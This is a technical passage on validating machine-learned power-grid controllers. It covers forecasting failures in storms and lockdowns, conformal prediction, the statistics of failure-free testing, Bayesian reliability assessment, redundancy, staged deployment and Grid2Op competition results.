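Operators also prevent most of the failures a model could learn from. Howland (2026) reports in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that better preparation and power transfers between regions helped to avoid planned blackouts in the bitter cold of early 2026. There is therefore no record of how the grid would have behaved without these measures.

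Interventions distort the records that do exist. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's measured demand peaked at 128,541 MW on 24 December 2022. Customers in demand-response programmes had cut their use by about 2,500 MW (Sotkiewicz, 2023, *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*). A model trained on the raw meter readings would underestimate the demand that extreme cold causes.

Simulation can fill the gaps, but simulated cases reproduce the simulator's errors. The solver that supplies the set-point network's training answers uses a mathematical model of the grid. If that model gives a line the wrong resistance, the network learns the same mistake, and test cases from the same model will not reveal it. Solvers also fail to find an answer more often when the grid is heavily stressed. If the developers discard those cases, they will have the least data near the limits.

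### Three forecasting failures

The best records of how learned models perform in unfamiliar conditions come from demand forecasting. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested a generalised additive model, which adds together separately learned curves for factors such as temperature, time of year and recent demand. The French electricity company EDF used this type of model, which is not a neural network, as its main forecasting tool. The researchers trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month of it, because demand was now lower for the same weather and weekday. Both figures slightly understate the error to expect in use, since the model was given observed temperatures instead of forecasts.

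They then kept the curves but rescaled them after each new observation using a Kalman filter. This cut the error to 3.66%, or to 2.73% if they also marked the date of the lockdown so that the filter would adjust faster. Combining 12 models, weighted by recent performance, reduced it to 2.54%. One of the 12 treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error was 6.09%, but its forecasts were too low while the others' were too high, and without it the combination's error was 3.01%.

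Updating a model doesn't always work this well. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), a random forest, which averages many learned decision trees, had the same 8.20% error before and after the researchers tuned it on lockdown data. Adding data on people's movements helped more, cutting a neural network's error by 3.38%. A model can also adapt too much. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes year-ahead forecasts that adapted to the lockdown drop in load and then stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year.

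Winter Storm Elliott caused a different kind of failure. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), PJM forecast a peak of 126,968 MW for 23 December 2022, which was 6.6% below the actual peak of 136,010 MW. Its forecast for the next day was 121,723 MW, 7.2% below the actual 131,113 MW. PJM combined several models trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and the cold fell outside that sample. PJM does not say what type of models they were.

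PJM's staff also contributed to the error. They adjust the models' output by hand, and because their holiday forecasts in earlier years had usually been too high, they had changed their process to correct for that. When demand on the 23rd at first came in below forecast, they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again on the 24th.

PJM blames its forecast error on a rare coincidence of a holiday and extreme cold. Sotkiewicz disagrees, arguing that the forecasters should have looked at the weather instead of the calendar. Similar temperatures in January 2014 had brought much higher demand, and Elliott's peaks would not have ranked among PJM's ten highest for winter. Sotkiewicz's argument about the cold is stronger, because a longer training period would have included 2014. But a longer period also has a drawback, because older data describe demand from older buildings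 and appliances.

PJM's demand forecast for 6 p.m. on the 23rd was 9.32% too low about 36 hours ahead and still 4.25% too low 15 minutes ahead. PJM was also losing generators, and by the next morning about 47,000 MW of capacity was unavailable, several times the forecasting error. The same cold caused both problems. Power Magazine reports a federal and industry finding that most grid operators had underestimated demand, one of them by as much as 11.6% a day ahead.

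Three years later, in Winter Storm Fern, PJM made the opposite error and forecast too much demand. It forecast a record 147 GW for 27 January 2026, but demand during the whole event peaked at 140 GW. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) defends the forecast as logical for the weather expected at the time, but temperatures turned out 6°F warmer. Schools and government offices also closed, and many schools announce closures overnight, after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline for the next day's forecast. Demand in Texas was also below forecast, according to ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026). Adapting a forecasting model better to past demand would not have given it the correct temperature or the list of closed schools.

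A monthly average can hide a week like this. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives PJM's average hourly error for January 2026 as 1.73%. Enverus, which sells a rival forecast, puts PJM's day-ahead error for 26 to 30 January at 3.89% and its own at 1.83%. After Winter Storm Elliott, the consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that the misses matter rather than the average error.

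### Testing whether an input is unusual

Software can compare each new input with the training data before the model's output goes anywhere. A common distance test uses the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new input, μ is the average training input and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how strongly the inputs vary together. Suppose two neighbouring towns have loads that each average 80% of nominal, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.9. If both loads are at 95%, d is 1.5, which is ordinary. If one is at 95% and the other at 65%, d is 6.7. A range check would pass both cases, but the distance test flags the second because the two loads almost never move this far in opposite directions.

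The test becomes less sensitive as the number of inputs grows. With the set-point network's 198 inputs, and assuming bell-shaped data, d² averages 198 for normal cases, with a standard deviation of about 20. One independent input that is five standard deviations off adds only about 25, which ordinary variation can hide. Engineers can make such deviations easier to detect by also testing smaller groups of inputs, such as the loads in one region.

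A density test instead measures how closely training cases surround the new one, for example by the distance to the tenth-nearest case. It works better when the data form separate clusters. If the training data contain summer evenings and winter mornings but nothing between, a case midway between them is close to the overall average, so the Mahalanobis test would classify it as typical, while a density test would show that no training cases are nearby.

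An input test could have flagged the cold of Winter Storm Elliott in advance, but it would probably have missed the French lockdown, because the temperatures and dates were normal and the demand that went with them had changed. Engineers have to monitor the model's errors to catch that kind of shift.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. If true values fall outside their intervals much more often than that probability implies, the model is probably being used outside the conditions defined for it. With 90% intervals and hourly forecasts, two or three values should fall outside on a typical day. If the errors were independent, eight or more would fall outside by chance on about one day in 600. In practice this happens somewhat more often, because errors in neighbouring hours tend to occur together.

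Split conformal prediction builds such intervals from any model's past errors. The developers set aside n calibration cases that the model did not train on and record the size of each error:

sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output and yᵢ the true value. The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Leaving ties aside, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to n + 1 (the largest), so

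P(rank of new error ≤ k) = k / (n + 1)

The new error has rank k or lower exactly when it is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration error. To keep the probability of a miss to α or less, the developers take

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q then contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

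Suppose that in nine calibration cases, the set-point network's power target for one generator differs from the solver's by 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 3.5, 4.1, 5.8 and 7.3 MW. For 80% coverage, k is 8 and q is 5.8. If the network proposes 200 MW, the interval for the solver's answer runs from 194.2 to 205.8 MW. For 90% coverage, q is 7.3. For 95%, k is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method cannot give a finite interval. A 99.9% interval needs at least 999 calibration cases.

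Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If storms make up 2% of hours, intervals can have 90% coverage overall while containing the true value in 91.8% of ordinary hours and in no storm hours.

### When new data differ from the calibration data

The derivation fails if the new case comes from different conditions, because its error is then no longer equally likely to take each rank. Suppose a storm doubles every error in the example. Only five of the nine doubled errors are 5.8 MW or less, so the 80% interval covers about 56% of cases. Obst and colleagues found that the average error grew about 3.5-fold during the French lockdown. If the errors had kept a bell-shaped distribution around zero and only grown by that factor, a 90% interval calibrated before the lockdown would have contained the true demand about 36% of the time.

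*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a correction for cases where the inputs change but their relation to the output does not. It weights each calibration case by

w(x) = dP_test(x) / dP(x)

which is how common the input x is now relative to how common it was in the calibration data. Cold days then count for more when the weather turns cold. This could not have repaired the lockdown forecasts, because the relation itself had changed. It would not have done much for Elliott either, since a calibration set from PJM's three training years would have contained no comparably cold days to weight. When conditions drift gradually, developers can give recent cases more weight instead.

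Adaptive conformal inference, one of the methods covered in *conformalForecast* (2026), a software package tried on Australian electricity price forecasts, drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects itself after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the interval at time t, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.018, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.002. Adding up the steps over T forecasts gives

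average miss rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜ₊₁) / (γT)

with the last α in the bracket taken after the final forecast. Since αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, a year of hourly forecasts that starts at α₁ = 0.10 must end with an average miss rate within about half a percentage point of 10%, whatever the data. The misses can still cluster in the first hours of a storm. Six in a row would push αₜ from 0.10 to below zero, where the method returns an infinitely wide interval. That works as an alarm but is no use as a forecast.

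*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) shows this trade-off by comparing six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hourly readings of electricity demand in New South Wales from the 1990s. Each method's intervals contained between 92.7% and 95% of readings, but the longest run of misses ranged from one reading to seven (three and a half hours), depending on the method. The intervals from one method were infinitely wide on average.

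Electricity prices are more volatile than demand, and adaptive methods have helped there too. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a result from European day-ahead markets, where feedback control restored coverage from about 74% to the intended 80%. It also cites intervals for Singapore by Chen and colleagues, whose coverage ranged from 90.48% to 99.11% depending on the season, against a target of 90%, so some were wider than necessary.

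A utility can count a demand forecast's misses only once it knows the true demand. But it can check the set-point network's proposals immediately by running the solver on the same inputs, so it could check a sample every hour and switch to the solver when misses accumulate. It would still have to check the resulting line flows, since even a small error can overload a line.

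## Calculating how much failure-free testing is needed

The most direct way to check whether a component meets a failure target is to run it many times within its operating conditions and count the failures. Stricter targets require more runs, and for the strictest, no test programme could last long enough.

### The 3/p rule

If a component fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a component this bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing every run:

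(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a component worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the tested component has a 95% chance of being good enough.

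The rule also gives only a minimum. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the same bound to object detection in vehicles, points out that any failure during the test raises the number of runs needed. One failure raises it to about 4.7/p and two to about 6.3/p. Requiring zero failures also rejects many good components. A component that fails at half the permitted rate passes a test of 3/p runs only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends a power analysis, which chooses the number of runs so that wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a component are both unlikely. A test of 20/p runs that allows up to 12 failures would accept that component 79% of the time, and would accept one that fails at the permitted rate less than 5% of the time. The tester has to fix the number of runs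 and allowed failures beforehand, because stopping when the results look good invalidates the confidence level.

### Test time for each SIL

For a component that works continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so T has to be about 3/λ. Taking the loosest rate in each SIL gives:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
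|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 10⁻² | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

The required number of demands is much easier to reach, because engineers can create demands on a test bench. The relay in the earlier hazard calculation is allowed to fail once in 200 demands, so it must respond correctly to 600 in a row. In service it would act about once in 20 years, but a technician who injects a simulated fault current every minute could complete the test in ten hours.

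Running many copies at once also saves time, since 34 installations accumulate 34 years of operation in one year. But the installations have to face different conditions, and 34 copies of the set-point network on the same grid would all face the same ones.

IEC 61508 gives mixed guidance on this kind of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a Safety-Critical Systems Club paper, Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while Part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

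### Testing the set-point network

Showing that the network makes a dangerous proposal less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 decisions with no dangerous proposals. At 288 decisions a day, that is 104 days. Showing that it meets the stricter limit from the classification, one in 1.2 million, takes 3.6 million decisions, or 34 years.

The 104-day test is feasible, but it provides little evidence of the network's safety in the hours that matter most. Suppose that nearly every load is close to its permitted maximum in 20 five-minute intervals a year, all on hot afternoons. A network that failed in half of these intervals would make ten dangerous proposals in the year's 105,120 runs. It would meet the target of one in 10,000 but be useless under stress. A 104-day test in spring might include none of these intervals.

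The utility therefore needs a separate target for stressed conditions. Even a modest target of less than one failure in 100 stressed intervals requires 300 such intervals without a failure. At 20 a year, that would take 15 years of operation, during which the grid would change and the developers would almost certainly retrain the network.

### Why neighbouring intervals are not independent

The 15-year estimate is still too optimistic because the rule assumes independent runs. Loads change little in five minutes, so a network that handles the 2:00 p.m. case correctly will probably handle the 2:05 case too, and the second success adds little evidence. Likewise, an error at 2:00 would probably recur at 2:05.

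Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model that makes this effect easy to calculate. In addition to the failure probability p, it has a probability r that one failure follows another. Failures then come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − r) runs. A test without failures can only show that bursts are rare, so the required number of runs becomes approximately

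n ≈ 3 / (p(1 − r))

If r is 0.9, a typical burst lasts ten intervals, or 50 minutes. The testing needed then rises from 30,000 decisions to 300,000, and from 104 days to almost three years. Developers cannot measure r from a test without failures, so they have to estimate it from simulation or from the network's near misses.

A more cautious approach is to count each episode as one trial. *Uncertainty Evaluation* allows for this in vehicle testing, where a whole recorded sequence can count as a single independent unit. If the 20 stressed intervals each year come from two hot afternoons, it takes 150 years to collect 300 independent afternoons. The right figure for the network is between 15 and 150 years, depending on how much the cases within an afternoon differ, and even 15 years is impractical.

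### The case against relying on testing alone

Two papers from 1993 made the general argument that testing cannot demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude after software has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

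t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure thus has an even chance of running as long again. After 104 days without failure, the set-point network would have a 50% chance of another 104. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. For even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours, an observer would first have to see 10⁹ hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

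Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and those that remain are rare. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time grew almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program again depends on a long run without failure. A retrained neural network needs a new failure-free run for the same reason.

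A good development process does not make up for insufficient testing either. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates the test time for a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A single unit on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

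They did find an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. Under the same reliability requirement, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need only 1.3 years of testing. They excluded this case because such systems are rarely real-time systems, and because checking each answer usually takes longer than producing it. The set-point network fits the exception fairly well. If a computer can generate a case, run the network and check the proposal in one second, 3.6 million runs take 42 days instead of 34 years.

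The difficulty is then the quality of the test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible, but say that doubts about the test harness and the oracle (whatever decides if each answer is correct) then become more important. An oracle that checks only present line flows would pass a network even if it broke the N-1 rule 3.6 million times. The simulated loads must also occur as often as they do on the real grid, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution found in operation.

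Littlewood and Strigini think the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on what evidence engineers can collect about each system, so applying the same limit to every system would be absurd. They never set a number, and they reject the reading, often repeated, that their 1993 argument proves nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

### Starting from prior evidence

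Developers usually have some evidence before a test begins, such as proofs, simulations or experience with similar systems, and Bayesian inference can combine it with the test results. This normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and the result depends heavily on it when the test data contain few or no failures.

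Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p to be demonstrated. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. For a test without failures, that prior puts probability θ on a failure probability of exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n successful runs, the confidence that the component meets the limit is at least

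θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Each success slightly favours ε over p, so the confidence rises with n. For the set-point network, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 and a goal of one in 100,000, reaching 95% takes:

| Prior confidence that the network meets the goal | Failure-free runs | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 29 |
| 50% | 32,700 | 114 |
| 10% | 57,100 | 198 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to less than a third of the 104 days, and weak prior evidence nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles, and with 10% prior confidence it rises to 476 million.

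The method works only if the prior confidence comes from evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the network cannot overload certain lines, rather than from the development team's optimism. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the prior contains no information about failure rates below ε.

Common priors that look neutral can require far less testing than more conservative assumptions do. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many successes would justify about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, requires 4,602. When they kept only a few of that prior's probabilities and assumed the worst about the rest, the number rose to 46,861.

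When tests may be correlated, more failure-free testing can reduce confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who is 75% confident that software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000, and has some doubt that the tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually falls. A very long run without failures is consistent with reliable software, but it is even more likely if the tests contain only easy cases or the oracle misses failures. The decline does not happen if the assessor has some initial confidence that the software contains no faults. Such confidence is plausible for a very simple reactor protection system, but hard to justify for a neural network.

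The amount of testing needed after a failure also depends on whether the records distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications and then one failure, an assessor who distinguishes the two kinds needs about 10¹³ more successes to regain confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who does not. A utility should therefore log whether each bad proposal overloaded a line, broke a voltage limit or left generation short.

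Evidence from an older version can count towards a new one, but it counts fully only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In the car example, the old version's 69 million miles are then enough for the new one. With 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles of its own, and with 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit when a vehicle moves to a new operating area. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence only from 84% to 90%.

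An owner can also start with a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft: the evidence at certification has to support only the first six months of flying by a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports the next six months with a larger fleet. A utility could similarly start with a few hours a day of low-risk operation. This limits the harm from an early mistake, but good results over a summer still provide little evidence of how the system will perform in its first ice storm.

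### Sampling rare events on purpose

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in a simulated test and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is how often case x occurs in reality and g(x) is how often the test generates it, the estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where Fᵢ is 1 if the network fails on case i and 0 if it doesn't.

Stressed intervals make up 0.019% of the set-point network's year. Suppose the developers draw half of a 10,000-case test from these intervals, and the network fails in 25 of the 5,000 stressed cases and in none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.00019/0.5 = 0.00038, so the estimated failure probability is 25 × 0.00038/10,000, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per case, which is about one failure in ten years. A test with realistic proportions would need about a million cases to find one failure.

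The result depends on the weights. If hot afternoons are now twice as frequent as the weights assume, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. A single failure among the ordinary cases would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, over 200 times as high. The absence of such failures in 5,000 cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none. A type of failure that the simulator cannot produce contributes nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the real grid. Salako and Muhammad similarly note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models, fully specified priors or detailed failure data. Importance sampling therefore suits problems like hot weather, where engineers know what the dangerous conditions look like and roughly how often they occur.

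### Several protections with modest targets

If two protections have to fail together before anyone is harmed, each can be held to a much weaker target. A utility might want harmful proposals to reach the generators in fewer than one run in ten million. Testing this directly would require 30 million runs, which would take 285 years. If the network makes a bad proposal at most once in 10,000 runs, and a separate checker misses at most one bad proposal in 1,000, the two rates multiply to one in ten million. The utility can test the network with 30,000 runs and the checker with 3,000 bad proposals.

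Littlewood and Strigini saw this as one way to avoid the problem. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so meeting a stricter overall target required separate protections.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the checker catches the network's own mistakes as reliably as it catches the ones in its test. If it misses one in five of the bad proposals that the network actually makes, perhaps because both rely on the same wrong line rating, a harmful proposal gets through once in 50,000 runs, which is 200 times the intended rate. The utility could test the checker on the network's real mistakes, but collecting 3,000 of them at one per 10,000 runs would take 30 million runs, about as many as testing the network and checker together would take.

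A system that runs three redundant versions of a program and takes a majority vote has a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input if each version fails independently on one input in a million. But Butler and Finelli argued that testers can confirm independence only by measuring how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system to the same level. Two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would most likely show no joint failure in a century of testing.

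### Separately written programs that fail together

Experiments on less reliable programs, where joint failures are frequent enough to count, have found evidence against the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment ran 27 versions on a million inputs, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

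*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such joint failures to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and similar reasoning. Versions can also fail together when their authors share no misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, if 1% of inputs are hard and each version fails on 7% of those and on nothing else, its average failure rate is 0.0007, as in the experiment. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.0007², or 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.07², or 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, 100 times higher.

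The second version is still worth having, since joint failures in this example are 14 times rarer than failures of one version alone. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites software researcher Les Hatton's similar conclusion that several versions can bring useful gains even if their failures aren't independent. But anyone who assumed independence in the safety argument would have claimed a 1,400-fold improvement.

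Two neural networks trained on the same solved cases would probably be a poor pair, because they would share the solver's errors and the same shortage of examples of extreme heat. Pairing a neural network with a protection relay is better, because the relay measures the current itself and works on a different principle.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed an argument for pairing a complex component with a very simple one. It asks for the probability that the simple component contains any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. A faultless checker cannot fail together with the network, so the probability that both fail on a given run is at most

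P(network fails) × P(checker has a fault)

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the resulting calculation as arithmetic that any engineer can do. If a network fails once in 10,000 runs and there is 95% confidence that the checker is faultless, the calculation gives one joint failure in 200,000 runs. The checker has to be simple enough to make that 95% believable, which usually rules out a second neural network. "Faultless" also has to cover the specification and the data, since perfect code can still apply the wrong limits or receive a false meter reading.

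## Testing controllers and language-model agents before deployment

A test run without failures is evidence only about the setting it took place in. The set-point network could make 30,000 decisions in a simulator without failing and still fail on its first day in service, because a meter reports in different units or a generator responds more slowly than the simulator assumed. Engineers therefore test a new controller in stages, replacing more of the simulated surroundings with real ones each time, and let it control equipment only in the last stage.

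### Five stages of testing

For the running example, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What is real | What would justify moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The recorded loads | No broken limits in a year that includes severe weather, or a known cause and a fix for each breach |
| Simulation | Only the network's own software | The grid stays within limits when engineers inject failures, and the fallback solver takes over whenever conditions leave the permitted range |
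| Hardware in the loop | The control computers, communication links and relays | Correct behaviour with late, missing and garbled messages, and after a restart |
| Shadow operation | Everything except the network's authority | Enough good decisions to support the target, over at least a summer and a winter, with every large disagreement with the solver explained |
| Limited authority | Everything, under a cap | The same evidence again before each increase in the cap |

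A year of loads recorded every five minutes gives 105,120 cases. At one second per case, the utility can compare all the network's proposals with the solver's answers and the grid's limits in 29 hours. This replay shows which hours the network handles badly, but it checks each proposal separately. For example, the network might set a generator's target at 200 MW, then 240, then 200 again. Each target is acceptable on its own, but if the generator can change its output by only 4 MW a minute, it moves 20 MW in five minutes and never reaches 240.

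A simulation catches this problem because each generator starts an interval in the state it was in at the end of the previous one. Engineers can also simulate failures they would never risk causing on a live grid, such as losing two lines during a heatwave while a third of the meters are not reporting. They should use a different grid model from the one that produced the training answers, because testing against the same model would not reveal that model's errors.

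In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator calculates the grid's response in real time and feeds it to the actual control equipment, which behaves as if it were connected to a live grid. The test is good at finding faults in the connections between parts. For example, the network might express power in units of 100 MW, as many grid programs do, while the control system reads values in megawatts, so a target of 200 MW would arrive as 2 MW.

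Shadow operation means running a new component on live data without letting its output affect the system. It shows how the component handles data from real meters and how often the grid is within the permitted operating conditions. It cannot show how the grid would have responded to proposals that nobody carried out, so engineers have to calculate that. Dispatchers should not see the component's proposals at first, because if they started to follow them, the utility could no longer compare the component with normal practice.

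When the neural network first gets some control, the utility can limit the harm it could do. It might let the network move five generators by up to 10 MW each from the solver's targets. The largest possible error in total generation is then 50 MW, which is small for a grid with enough reserve to survive the loss of a 500 MW generator. But 50 MW could still overload a line that is close to its limit, so the utility would begin in hours when no line is near its limit. If the developers retrain the network, it goes back to replay testing.

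### The Grid2Op competitions

Most of the public evidence on learned grid controllers comes from simulation, and much of that from a single simulator, Grid2Op, which the French transmission operator RTE developed for the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, in which the controller receives the state of the grid every five simulated minutes and may act on it. The most studied action is rearranging a substation. The controller assigns each connected line, generator and load to one of the substation's two internal buses, which redirects power without the cost of changing any generator's output. A substation with N connected elements has up to 2ᴺ arrangements, so one with ten elements has up to 1,024.

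The simulator disconnects lines that stay overloaded, which can overload others, and a blackout ends the episode early. The usual measure is how long the grid runs without a blackout. Doing nothing is a fair baseline because the grid starts in a stable arrangement.

The 2026 edition, AI4RealNet, used a 118-bus network with 62 generators and episodes of one week. A simulated opponent disconnected lines without warning, choosing from 22 lines in three regions. Controllers could also change generator output, curtail renewables and use storage. The score for each episode was

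0.8 × operation score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

and both parts ran from −100 to 100. The operation score falls as costs rise, including the cost of a blackout. An immediate failure scores −100 and doing nothing scores 0. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. The entry completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test and scored 64.39. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, which was easily fast enough.

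Reinforcement learning has done well in these competitions, but rule-based agents have been close behind. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) lists winners from 2019 to 2023 that all used some form of learning or search, usually with hand-written rules added, and notes that expert systems without reinforcement learning took several top-three places. Research has since moved on to grids with several controllers. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this case, since control of real grids is often decentralised.

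### How much of the performance comes from learning

A controller can choose an action directly from what it learned in training, or it can simulate several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. Most successful agents do both, and several 2026 experiments help show how much each method contributes.

Zetto and colleagues compared agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, with agents modelled on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. An AlphaZero-style agent searches a tree of possible action sequences, simulating each one and extending the most promising. The study used a 14-bus grid and episodes of 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

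| Agent | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing generator output | 20.7% |
| PPO, rearranging substations | 40.3% |
| Improved PPO with added rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style, original reward | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style, simple survival reward | 98.4% |

The last improvement came from simplifying the reward to 1 for each step the grid survived and 0 for a blackout or illegal action. Rewards that also counted costs or spare line capacity gave worse results. The agent did at least as well, and learned fastest, when its only input was the line loadings.

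In a separate comparison, Zetto and colleagues removed the learned guidance from the search. The agent survived 7,220 steps on average, compared with 7,250 when a learned policy guided the search. A neural network still learned to copy the search's choices, but the small difference suggests that the search found good actions with little help from the learned policy. They conclude that the intelligence in grid control may come more from search and physics-based rules than from the learned policy.

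Krame Kadurha and colleagues submitted a controller with no learned decision rule. It lists candidate actions using approximate power-flow formulas, a library of substation arrangements and a conventional optimiser. It then simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, a method called rollout. They had also tried three learned components. A network that proposed extra candidates improved the score by too little for the test to detect, and a network that ranked candidates only matched the hand-written ranking. A network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before.

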